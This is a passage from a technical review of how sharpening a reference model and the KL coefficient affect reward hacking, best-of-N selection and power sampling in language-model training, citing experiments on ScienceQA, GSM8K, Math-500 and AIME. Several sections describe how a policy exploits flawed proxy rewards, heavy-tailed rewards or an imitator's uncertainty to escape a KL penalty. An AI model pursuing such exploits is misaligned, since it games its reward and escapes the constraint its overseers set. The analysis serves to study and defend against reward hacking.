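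Training without a reference can work. SimPO, which learns from a fixed set of preference pairs, has no reference model and often performs well. Çağatan and Akgün derive it from the same maximum-entropy objective. They suggest that the fixed dataset and a target margin between good and bad responses provide some of the stability that a reference normally would.

### Fitting α to trusted answers

A developer who doesn't know whether the likely responses are good can estimate the best α from examples. Wang and colleagues propose a calibration algorithm that needs a trusted score, which they call the gold reward, for a small number of prompts:

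1. Sample several candidates per prompt from the reference.
2. Record each candidate's log-probability, proxy reward and gold reward.
3. Starting from α = 1 and 1/β = 1, weight the candidates for each prompt in proportion to exp((α−1) log π_ref + r/β).
4. Adjust α and the reward weight 1/β by gradient ascent to increase the weighted average of the gold reward.

Once the weights are fixed, the model can answer new prompts without the gold reward. If the combined score ranks a correct answer first on every calibration prompt, concentrating more probability on the top-ranked answer always helps, so the weights could grow without limit. An optional penalty on large weights prevents this.

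Their main experiment used LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images, on the multiple-choice benchmark ScienceQA. They built a synthetic proxy reward that favored a wrong answer at a chosen error rate. They fitted the weights on 200 questions and tested them on another 4,041. Because each question had only a few possible answers, they could calculate the tempered and tilted policy exactly.

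Without any reward, ordinary sampling was right 63.4% of the time. Always choosing the most likely answer, which is the limit of infinite sharpening, raised this to 66.1%, a gain of less than three points. The calibrated combination of the model and the proxy generally did better than either alone.

The best α was near zero for a very accurate proxy and larger for a moderately accurate one. Below about 40% accuracy, roughly the level of random guessing on these questions, the best reward weight became negative. This is because a proxy that does worse than chance provides useful evidence about which answer is wrong. When Wang and colleagues fixed α at 1 and ruled out negative reward weights, the best weight below about 40% accuracy was zero. They note that this restricted version is essentially HedgeTune, an existing method.

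We can work out roughly how the reward weight should change. Suppose that a question has four options, that the proxy gives 1 to one of them and 0 to the rest, and that its mistakes are spread evenly and don't depend on the model's. If the proxy's accuracy is a, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of the rewarded option by 3a/(1−a). With α = 1, this corresponds to a reward weight of log(3a/(1−a)):

| Proxy accuracy | Factor on the odds | Reward weight 1/β |
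|---|---|---|
| 90% | 27 | 3.3 |
| 60% | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| 25% | 1 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.33 | −1.1 |

These weights give the correct probabilities if the model is well calibrated. To maximize accuracy when sampling, one would then multiply α and 1/β by the same large number, which is equivalent to lowering the temperature of the finished policy.

The ScienceQA experiment is well controlled, but it leaves out much of what makes reward hacking difficult. Each question has at most five options, so there is no large space to search for a rare exploit. The proxy's errors also followed a preset rate, whereas reinforcement learning finds responses where a reward model errs. Single-token answers also rule out length bias. The fitted values of α therefore shouldn't be used for full-length responses.

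Real reward models also tend to share errors with the reference, since developers often build both from the same pretrained model. Wang and colleagues analyze this for questions with two options, assuming the models' scores follow a joint normal distribution. In a case where two models are each right 84.1% of the time, combining them raises accuracy to 92.1% if their scores are uncorrelated, 87.6% at a correlation of 0.5 and 84.8% at 0.9. If a reward model overrates the same bad answers that the reference already favors, sharpening the reference provides little independent protection.

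### Pooling four models

Wang and colleagues used the same algorithm to fit the weights in their GSM8K pool of four language models. They sampled up to 200 candidates per problem from one of the models, calibrated on 200 problems, and tested on 1,119.

| Generating model | Ordinary sampling | Calibrated pool | Best-of-N with the best scorer | Generator's fitted weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 60.1% | 59.4% | −0.04 |
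| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 64.2% | 63.2% | −2.36 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 76.1% | 75.5% | 17.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 83.9% | 84.5% | 8.82 |

The accuracies are averages over different numbers of candidates. Most of the improvement came from scoring the candidates with better models, since best-of-N with the best scorer did almost as well as the calibrated pool. Taking the candidate with the highest pooled score, instead of sampling one, added another 0.4 to 2.6 points.

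The generators' fitted weights are more relevant to sharpness. The two weaker generators received weights near or below zero and the two stronger ones received large positive weights, as one would expect if amplifying a model's preferences helps only when they are informative. But the amount of sharpening is smaller than the weights suggest, because they apply to per-token averages. For a 200-token answer, a weight of 17.0 corresponds to an α of about 1.08, and a weight of −2.36 to about 0.98.

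### Likelihood as a regularizer for best-of-N

Adding the reference's log-probability to the score is an obvious way to make best-of-N less prone to hacking. Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, derive such a method from the KL penalty. A policy that always gives the response y has a KL of −log π_ref(y), so they choose the candidate with the highest value of

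$$r(y) + \beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$$

This is the soft best-of-N score for α = 2, except that the method always takes the top candidate instead of sampling. In tests with a Mistral model on the AlpacaFarm instruction dataset, the method improved only marginally on plain best-of-N.

The likelihood term can easily be large enough to overwhelm the reward. For a question about actors who started on Broadway, the negative log-probabilities of 128 sampled responses ranged from 627 to 5,870 nats. At β = 0.05, this difference equals 262 reward points. Much of the variation probably comes from response length.

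Likelihood was also a poor measure of how typical a response's content was. Jinnai and colleagues represented the sampled responses as points in a space of meanings and measured each one's distance from the center. This distance had a correlation below 0.1 with log-probability. They point out that "Yes I will do it" and "Yes I'll do it" count as entirely different responses in a KL calculation.

MBR-BoN replaces log-probability with a candidate's average similarity in meaning to the other samples. It outperformed plain best-of-N in most settings with three weak reward models, whose rankings correlated at 0.32 to 0.40 with those of a stronger evaluation model. Its selected responses had lower proxy rewards but higher evaluation scores than those from best-of-N, which is consistent with less reward hacking. When the proxy and the evaluation model agreed closely, MBR-BoN had little or no advantage.

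Measuring typicality by meaning also addresses the stock-phrase problem, because honest responses that mean the same thing count together even when their wording differs. A sharpened reference weighs each wording against the exploit separately. Measuring by meaning would still favor an exploit that most of the samples shared.

*Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (Ichihara, 2025) interprets regularized best-of-N as maximizing the worst-case reward over a set of possible errors in the proxy. A simple variant that regularizes sentence length outperformed the earlier methods. This is a further hint that likelihood is a poor regularizer, although length control may simply suit the reward models in that experiment.

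Theory gives limited guidance about how sharp the reference should be. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, bound the regret of best-of-N, which is the amount of true reward it loses compared with the best possible policy:

$$\text{regret} \le \sqrt{\varepsilon}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{p_{\mathrm{proxy}}}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{p_{\mathrm{true}}}}\right) + 2R\,\sqrt{\tfrac12\log\!\Big(1+\frac{1/p_{\mathrm{proxy}}-1}{N}\Big)}$$

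Here ε is the largest squared error in the proxy reward and R is the maximum reward. The reference gives probability p_proxy to the responses with the highest proxy reward, and p_true to those with the highest true reward. Both probabilities measure coverage, so the bound suggests that a good reference should cover both kinds of response.

The bound is misleading for a rare exploit. In the earlier example, p_proxy is 0.01, p_true is 0.70 and √ε is 2, so the first term is about 22, even though the regret cannot exceed 1. Sharpening to α = 2 makes the exploit rarer, which raises the term to about 137 but lowers the chance that best-of-10 returns the exploit from 9.6% to 0.2%. The bound is informative when the reward error is small, but a developer can't use it to decide whether to sharpen the reference against a serious exploit.

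Aminian and colleagues also compared a strong and a weak reward model, using the 1B version of OLMo 2 to generate candidates and a language model as the judge. With the weak reward model, best-of-N got worse at large N, and soft selection, which corresponds to a larger β, reduced the decline. Their bounds also imply that an intermediate β can be better than always taking the top score when the proxy is wrong.

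### If reward errors have heavy tails

The threshold assumes that an exploit's reward advantage is limited. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a KL penalty can fail if the proxy reward has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of a reward above x falls more slowly than any exponential decay in x.

Suppose the reference gets a proxy reward above x with probability 1/x². A new policy copies the reference, except that once in every 100,000 responses it gets a proxy reward above one million. This adds at least 10 points to its average proxy reward, but its KL from the reference is about 0.00015 nats. The true reward hardly changes, because nearly all the responses are the same as the reference's. With ever larger and rarer rewards, the average proxy reward can grow without limit while the KL approaches zero. If the reference instead got a proxy reward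 above x with probability e⁻ˣ, the same change would have a KL of about 10 nats.

Sharpening raises the proxy advantage that every exploit needs to overtake an honest answer, but with a heavy tail, large enough exploits still overtake it however sharp the reference is. Suppose an exploit with proxy advantage x is x³ times less likely than an honest answer under the unsharpened reference. It overtakes the honest answer when x exceeds 3αβ log x. At β = 0.5 and α = 2, this happens for all advantages above about 4.5. Sharpening to α = 10 raises the threshold to 62, and α = 100 raises it to about 1,040.

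With a light tail, sharpening can suppress all exploits. If an exploit with reward advantage x is eˣ times less likely under the original reference, the log of that ratio is also x, so the exploit wins when αβ is below 1, whatever the value of x. At β = 0.5, any α above 2 therefore suppresses every such exploit.

Sharpening could turn a heavy tail into a light one if very high rewards are fairly common in total only because many different responses receive them, each extremely unlikely. Sharpening penalizes each response for its own improbability, so it would remove the heavy tail if these responses' log-probabilities fell in proportion to their rewards. This could happen if higher scores required ever longer strings of odd tokens, but not with a short, fluent exploit.

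Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found little sign of heavy tails. The distribution of Starling 7B-alpha's scores was approximately normal for 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat but more ambiguous for random tokens. The highest-scoring token sequence they found in a search had a log-probability of about −1,340. A policy that used it 1% of the time would have a KL of 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.02 points of reward. Sharpening the reference to α = 2 would roughly double that KL.

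The objection is therefore more serious for future reward sources than for these two models. A bounded reward, such as 0 or 1 from an answer check, prevents this failure. Even with an unbounded, heavy-tailed reward, Kwa and colleagues note that many other kinds of policy also score well, so training may not find the catastrophic ones. Their guarantee for light tails is also limited because it assumes that the reward error is independent of the true reward.

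### When the reference is unsure

Another objection, from Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, is that a policy can stay close to a model that imitates trustworthy people without staying close to the people themselves. Suppose the people never take a certain harmful action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 0.5%. A policy identical to the imitator also takes the action 0.5% of the time, so its KL divergence is zero from the imitator but infinite from the people.

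An imitator that reasons well under uncertainty must make such errors in new situations, because its data don't show what the people it imitates would do. Cohen and colleagues analyze an idealized imitator that considers every computable explanation of its data and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. For any program that fits the data so far, there is a modified version that behaves the same way until some unprecedented event and then maximizes the agent's reward. Both versions fit past data equally well, so the data cannot rule out the modified one.

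If the modification takes Δ extra bits of code, the modified programs keep at least a 2^(−Δ) share of the imitator's belief. The KL divergence from switching to reward maximization after the event is then at most about Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats. With Δ = 20 and β = 0.05, the total penalty is at most 0.69 points, no matter how long the agent keeps collecting reward.

More data help very little. As the imitator gets more data, the simplest event that hasn't yet appeared in them becomes more complex, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity.

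Sharpening can help if the imitator has a strong and sensible default. If the imitator gives the default nearly all of its probability and the harmful plan 2⁻²⁰, setting α = 2 doubles the log-ratio between the two, which raises the penalty for switching to the plan from 0.69 to 1.39 points. The penalty is still fixed, so a large enough reward can exceed it.

If the imitator is uncertain, sharpening may do nothing. When 1,000 plans are equally likely and one is harmful, the harmful one keeps a probability of 0.1% at any α. If the harmful plan is slightly more likely than the others, sharpening raises its probability. Tempering changes how concentrated the reference's probabilities are but adds no information about what the trusted people would do.

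This also limits what we can conclude from the door-opening experiment, in which policies learned better when the reference was less certain in unfamiliar situations. That uncertainty let the policy move away from the reference's poor actions and optimize a reward that was correct. When the reward is flawed, the same freedom makes an exploit easier to find.

The theory describes an ideal reasoner, not a neural network, so its practical importance is uncertain. Cohen and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model with reinforcement learning, using the Mixtral-8x7B base model as the reference. Mixtral rarely assigned very low probability to simple behaviors, and the trained policy exploited this. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic.

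One proposal is to replace the imitator with one that asks for help when it is uncertain. In theory, this stops the policy from exploiting the imitator's uncertainty. However, the ideal version requires too much computation, and the proposal did not include a practical approximation to test.

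## Experiments that vary sharpness and the KL coefficient

Mittal and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on how α and β interact. They trained three small language models on mathematics at several values of each. Sharpening did serious damage at a moderate KL coefficient and almost none at a very small one, and most of the damage came from responses becoming too short. Other experiments that sharpen a model without any reward have conflicting results.

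### Four exponents and three KL coefficients

Mittal and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, using each model as its own reference and basing the reward on a check of the final answer. They set α to 1, 1.25, 2 or 4 and β to 0.01 or 0.0001. A third set of runs had no reward, equivalent to an infinite β, and trained the model only towards the power distribution. The 3B models trained for 500 steps with responses of up to 2,048 tokens, and the 4B model for 1,000 steps with up to 4,096. Each step used eight responses per problem, with 32 problems for the 3B models and 64 for the 4B model.

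The table gives pass@1 and pass@16 at the last checkpoint, in percent.

| | α = 1 | α = 1.25 | α = 2 | α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B on Math-500, no reward | 38.5 / 78.0 | 38.5 / 64.3 | 17.6 / 30.4 | 9.2 / 15.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B on Math-500, β = 0.01 | 49.0 / 78.1 | 47.5 / 79.1 | 46.7 / 69.5 | 34.6 / 49.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B on Math-500, β = 0.0001 | 50.9 / 78.5 | 51.6 / 78.5 | 50.9 / 78.6 | 50.2 / 78.5 |
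| Qwen3-4B on AIME 2024, no reward | 29.5 / 45.6 | 35.2 / 62.2 | 22.2 / 41.1 | 23.0 / 42.2 |
| Qwen3-4B on AIME 2024, β = 0.01 | 36.9 / 56.7 | 36.3 / 60.0 | 31.4 / 54.4 | 24.1 / 40.0 |
| Qwen3-4B on AIME 2024, β = 0.0001 | 45.3 / 71.1 | 44.2 / 66.7 | 44.4 / 64.4 | 40.1 / 66.7 |

The likelihood bonus from the derivation of the optimum, β(α−1) log π_ref, explains most of this pattern. Suppose a worked solution has 300 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.3, for a total of −90. At β = 0.01, the bonus lowers its reward by 0.23 points at α = 1.25, 0.9 at α = 2 and 2.7 at α = 4. A correct answer earns 1 point, so at α = 4 a response that stops almost immediately can score higher than a correct solution. At β = 0.0001, the deduction at α = 4 is 0.03 points.

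The results for Qwen2.5-3B fit the calculation well. At β = 0.01, its pass@1 on Math-500 was 64.0%, 64.6% and 63.7% for the first three values of α, then 19.4% at α = 4. Without a reward, the α = 4 run scored 19.8%, so rewarding correct answers did not improve the model's final accuracy at that α.

The results at β = 0.0001 are weaker evidence that α is harmless when β is small, because a penalty this weak probably had almost no influence within 500 steps. Llama trained with no KL penalty reached a pass@1 of 51.5%, about the same as in these runs. At the exact optimum, α would still matter, because the policy would keep the tempered reference's relative odds among correct answers.

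### Length collapse and lost coverage

In the Llama runs at β = 0.01, pass@16 fell from 78.1% to 49.2% as α rose, which looks like a large loss of coverage. To test whether it was, Mittal and colleagues repeated the 3B runs at a fixed response length, so that stopping early no longer raised a response's likelihood. The table compares pass@16 on Math-500 at β = 0.01.

| | α = 1 | α = 1.25 | α = 2 | α = 4 |
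|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, variable length | 78.1% | 79.1% | 69.5% | 49.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, fixed length | 78.9% | 80.4% | 78.3% | 77.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, variable length | 88.7% | 88.2% | 87.0% | 30.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, fixed length | 89.0% | 88.5% | 89.1% | 87.7% |

With length fixed, Llama's loss between α = 1 and α = 4 shrinks from 28.9 points to 1.7, and Qwen's from 58.4 to 1.3. Length collapse therefore caused nearly all of the loss. Qwen3-4B had no fixed-length runs, so we can't tell how much of its decline on AIME came from length collapse.

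The fixed-length runs without a reward give a better estimate of the harm from sharpening itself. The last column of results for these runs comes from training only to maximize likelihood, which is the limit as the reference becomes infinitely sharp.

| | α = 1 | α = 1.25 | α = 2 | α = 4 | Maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, pass@1 | 38.5% | 45.7% | 46.4% | 44.7% | 44.5% |
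| Llama-3.2-3B, pass@16 | 78.0% | 79.9% | 77.5% | 75.9% | 72.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, pass@1 | 58.3% | 62.1% | 61.2% | 61.2% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, pass@16 | 87.5% | 88.3% | 86.4% | 84.2% | 79.6% |

The trade-off between accuracy and coverage is visible but small here. Mild sharpening slightly raises both pass@1 and pass@16. At α = 4, pass@16 is 2 to 3 points below the original model's, and in the limit it is 6 to 8 points below, while pass@1 stays above the original model's.

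These figures probably understate the loss of diversity. Pass@16 requires only one correct answer among 16 samples, so a model could lose most of its solution methods without a drop in its score. This experiment did not measure the variety of correct solutions directly, as the sweep on ModeBench did. The fixed-length runs may also have stopped well short of their sharpest targets.

### Early stopping and the gains at α = 1.25

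With early stopping, most of the collapsed runs still produced a good checkpoint. At α = 4 and β = 0.01, Qwen2.5-3B scored 63.5% on Math-500 at its best checkpoint and 19.4% at the end of training. In the same setting, Llama's pass@16 was 76.5% at its best checkpoint and 49.2% at its last.

However, a method that trains without checked answers may still need them to choose a checkpoint. When Mittal and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B only to produce likely responses, the training reward kept rising even as validation accuracy dropped sharply.

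Mittal and colleagues conclude that combining mild sharpening with a reward sometimes brings marginal gains on harder problems. The best checkpoint of Qwen3-4B at β = 0.0001 scored 47.0% on AIME 2024 with α = 1.25 and 45.3% with α = 1. On AIME 2025, α = 1.25 scored lower, at 33.6% against 35.8%. When the last checkpoints' scores are averaged over both values of β and three contests (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and the 2025 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, or HMMT), α = 1.25 improved pass@1 by only about 0.25 points.

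Differences of a few points mean little on tests this small. Each AIME year has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points of pass@16. Training with α = 1 and β = 0.0001 is almost the same as training with no KL penalty, yet the two Qwen3-4B runs differed by 4.4 points on AIME 2024 and 3.6 on AIME 2025, which gives a rough idea of the noise. The tables don't report the spread over repeated training runs.

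The gains from mild sharpening without a reward are harder to dismiss. At α = 1.25, Qwen3-4B's pass@16 rose from 45.6% to 62.2% on AIME 2024, from 40.0% to 52.2% on AIME 2025 and from 21.1% to 28.9% on HMMT. Sharpening alone should not improve coverage this much. The length limit may explain the gains. If the original model often ran out of tokens before answering, a slight preference for shorter responses would help it finish.

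### A reward that was hard to hack

The grid doesn't test whether a sharper reference prevents reward hacking. Its reward was based on checking the final answer against a known solution, so the proxy reward and the true reward were almost the same. A test would need a learned reward model with exploitable errors and a separate measure of quality, so that the model's scores could be compared with that measure as α changes. Wang and colleagues came closer by using a deliberately flawed proxy, but they used multiple-choice questions and no reinforcement learning.

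In Mittal and colleagues' runs, the policy gained reward under the combined objective by stopping early, and its answers got worse. If it exploited anything, it exploited likelihood. A developer who sharpens the reference to suppress exploits of a reward model therefore adds likelihood as a second proxy, which has a known exploit.

The grid also leaves out flattened references and every finite β above 0.01. At β = 0.1, a correct answer would be worth only 10 nats of log-probability instead of 100. By the calculation above, collapse would then begin at a much smaller α, but no run tests this.

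### Sharpening without a reward

Mittal and colleagues' no-reward runs are much less encouraging than the results that made power sampling popular. Karan and Du compared ordinary sampling, low-temperature decoding and power sampling at α = 4 against models trained on mathematics with GRPO. GPQA is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions.

| Model and benchmark | Ordinary | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
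|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Math-500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Math-500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 27.8% | 30.3% | 31.8% | 35.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, Math-500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
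| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, GPQA | 27.3% | 29.3% | 36.4% | 35.9% |

Power sampling beat GRPO on HumanEval with every model. On the other two benchmarks, it scored slightly below GRPO with the Qwen models and above it with Phi. GRPO had barely improved Phi on mathematics and had made it worse at coding. Low-temperature decoding alone achieved 63% to 77% of power sampling's improvement on Math-500.

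The HumanEval comparison depends heavily on the evaluation setup. Ordinary sampling from Qwen2.5-7B scored 32.9% in Karan and Du's evaluation but 64.0% in that of Azizi and colleagues. For Phi, the scores were 21.3% and 51.8%. These gaps are far larger than the 6-point lead over GRPO with Qwen2.5-7B, and a better setup could have changed the GRPO scores too.

Power sampling also did well with several attempts per problem. On Math-500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Karan and Du found that its pass@k exceeded GRPO's at every k above 1 and matched the base model's at large k. Azizi and colleagues obtained nearly the same curve with their faster sampler, which reached about 98% at k = 16, while GRPO levelled off near 90%. Power sampling seems at first to give the accuracy of a sharpened model without the loss of coverage.

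Training on a reward doesn't always limit coverage this way. In Mittal and colleagues' experiment, training Qwen3-4B with no KL penalty raised pass@16 on AIME 2024 from 45.6% to 66.7%. Power sampling at α = 4 reached a pass@16 of 52.2% on the same problems, and its pass@1 was 27.6%, slightly below the 29.5% from ordinary sampling.

In that last comparison, something other than sharpening lowered the power sampler's accuracy. At α = 1 the power distribution is the original model, so power sampling should match ordinary sampling. Mittal and colleagues' implementation instead scored 22.4% on AIME 2024, compared with 29.5% for ordinary sampling. It scored 16.0% against 27.6% on AIME 2025, and 47.7% against 58.3% with Qwen2.5-3B on Math-500. Compared with the sampler's own result at α = 1, α = 4 gained 5 points on AIME 2024 and 8 on AIME 2025. Beam search, another way to look for likely responses,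 did not have this problem and roughly matched ordinary sampling on both years of AIME.

### A replication on contest problems

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, October 2026) gives a second test on hard problems. It compares power sampling, averaged over eight runs, with GRPO-trained versions of the same models. The power sampling used Karan and Du's settings (α = 4, 16 blocks and ten moves per block) and a limit of 8,192 tokens.

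| Model and benchmark | Greedy | Ordinary, T = 0.6 | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base, Math-500 | 71.8% | 71.1% | 73.5% | 84.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, Math-500 | 74.6% | 76.0% | 78.5% | 89.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Math-500 | 46.8% | 46.2% | 49.7% | 59.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, AIME 2024 | 16.7% | 10.0% | 9.6% | 23.1% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, AIME 2025 | 13.3% | 9.6% | 13.8% | 22.9% |
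| Qwen3-8B-Base, AIME 2025 | 23.3% | 20.8% | 20.4% | 26.3% |

Power sampling improved every model Zhang and colleagues tested on Math-500, but by 2 to 4 points instead of the 11 to 25 that Karan and Du reported. The gains differ partly because Zhang and colleagues' baseline used a temperature of 0.6, which already sharpens the distribution over each token, while Karan and Du's baseline sampled from the unsharpened model. Karan and Du's gain over low-temperature decoding was only 3 to 8 points.

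The sampler gave no consistent gain on AIME. Qwen3-4B-Base improved on the 2025 problems, but only to the level of greedy decoding. The sampler also produced more responses with no final answer (22.4%, up from 12.2%) and more that ended in repetition (13.1%, up from 6.7%). Repeated text is highly predictable, so a method that favours likely responses can keep generating it.

Coverage did not improve in the replication either. Given eight attempts per problem, Qwen3-4B-Base solved 400 of the 500 Math-500 problems with power sampling and 408 with ordinary sampling. Ten problems were solved only with ordinary sampling and two only with power sampling. Power sampling raised pass@1 mainly by making the model more reliable on problems it could already solve.

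Zhang and colleagues then asked which changes do produce GRPO's improvement. They let the base model write each response, but inserted the GRPO model's most likely token wherever it differed from the base model's. This affected about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the pass@1 gain on 120 AIME problems, where GRPO had raised accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. Just forcing the base model to begin with "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain.

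In a further control, Zhang and colleagues kept the same opening but used the base model's top token at the points of disagreement. Accuracy reached only 14.7%, compared with 18.4% when they used the GRPO model's token. The base model's top tokens produced less than a third of the later improvement. Most of it required tokens that the base model ranked lower, which sharpening with a higher α doesn't reliably select.

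### Why the results differ

Task difficulty is a likely explanation, because sharpening raises accuracy only where the model already favours correct answers. *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) makes this precise for tasks where an answer is either right or wrong. Let P(α) be the probability of a correct response under the power distribution. Let δ(α) be the average log-probability of correct responses under the original model minus that of incorrect ones, with both averages taken over the power distribution. Differentiating P gives

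$$\frac{dP}{d\alpha} = P(1-P)\,\delta(\alpha)$$

If P is 60% and δ is 1 nat, raising α from 1 to 1.25 raises accuracy by about 6 points. If P is 10% and δ is −1 nat, the same change lowers it by about 2 points. δ also varies with α. As sharpening shifts probability towards responses that stop early, wrong answers can become the more likely group, and accuracy then starts to fall after rising.

The replication supports this explanation, since the same models and sampler improved on Math-500 but not consistently on AIME. But harder problems also need longer solutions, and samplers work less well on long responses, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of difficulty.

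The gain from sharpening also depends on whether the model has been tuned. In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B on Math-500. Sequential Monte Carlo at α = 4 raised the base model's score from 39.0% to 70.6%, but the tuned model's only from 73.1% to 76.9%. Tuned models are already much sharper, so they have less to gain. For reasoning models, Azizi and colleagues report that strong sharpening from the first token can cut the reasoning short. Low-temperature decoding lowered Qwen3-4B's HumanEval score from 46.8% to 40.8%, while their own sampler, which raises α gradually, increased it to 50.6%. Tuning alone can't explain the weak AIME results, because Zhang and colleagues' Qwen models were untuned.

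All of these comparisons are hard to interpret because the samplers may not have converged. Talwar and colleagues argue that existing samplers don't reach the power distribution with realistic amounts of compute. At α = 4, Metropolis-Hastings accepted moves almost entirely according to whether they raised the likelihood, so it behaved like a greedy search. Sequential Monte Carlo began with 64 candidates, but within 64 tokens a handful carried most of the weight, and the final candidates had only six distinct openings among them. On a Math-500 problem they examined closely, its samples had nearly the same likelihoods at α = 1.5, 2 and 4. This may be why Karan and Du found accuracy roughly stable for every α above 2.

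A much cruder method did almost as well as sequential Monte Carlo. Talwar and colleagues generated 16 low-temperature candidates, and every 64 tokens they kept the four most likely and duplicated them. This came within 1 point of sequential Monte Carlo on Math-500 for all three models, but was 1.5 to 3.2 points behind on GPQA. The benefit seems to come largely from selecting likely text, whether or not the result follows the power distribution.

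Talwar and colleagues also trained models towards the power distribution itself, starting from low-temperature decoding so that the models had to learn only the correction for future tokens. At α = 4, the base Qwen2.5-7B collapsed to very short responses. The chat-tuned version reached 78.4% on Math-500 and 41.0% on GPQA, better than any sampler they tried. They suggest that chat tuning had given it a stronger prior on answer length. However, Mittal and colleagues' tuned 3B models collapsed at α = 4, so tuning does not reliably prevent collapse. Mittal and colleagues also trained for longer at a single α, with 500 steps, while Talwar and colleagues spent 200 steps at each of four increasing values.

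In the tuned Qwen model, pass@k fell as α rose, but at α = 1.5 it was still higher than the original model's for large k. This agrees with the small improvements in pass@16 that Mittal and colleagues saw at α = 1.25. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) also supports moderate values. It trained models on samples weighted by the power distribution and estimated the effective exponent of each trained model. These estimates ranged from only 1.19 to 2.02, yet accuracy on Math-500 rose by up to 23 points over the untrained model at the same temperature. Some of the gains that other papers report for α = 4 may therefore come from a much smaller effective exponent.

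A single α also changes some problems far more than others. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, show that for α close to 1, the KL divergence between the power distribution and the original model is approximately

$$\frac{(\alpha-1)^2}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}\big[\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big]$$

At α = 1.25, the divergence is about 0.8 nats for a problem whose response log-probabilities have a standard deviation of 5 nats, and about 12.5 nats if the standard deviation is 20 nats. So an α that is mild for short answers may be extreme for long ones.

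Yang and colleagues found that this can hurt when a developer combines several samples. They drew eight responses per problem from each of three models, on three benchmarks, and picked the answer with the most support. When they weighted the responses as α = 4 requires, the score fell in seven of nine cases, by up to 18.5 points. A response that is 10 nats more likely than another then counts e³⁰ times as much, so the most likely response usually decides the vote alone. In one representative case, the average probability on correct answers rose from 43.3% to 46.4%, but the correct answer's average lead over its strongest rival fell from 13.2 points to −7.2. Weighting responses by their likelihood rank within each problem, and capping the advantage of the top ones, reduced the largest loss to 1.0 point.
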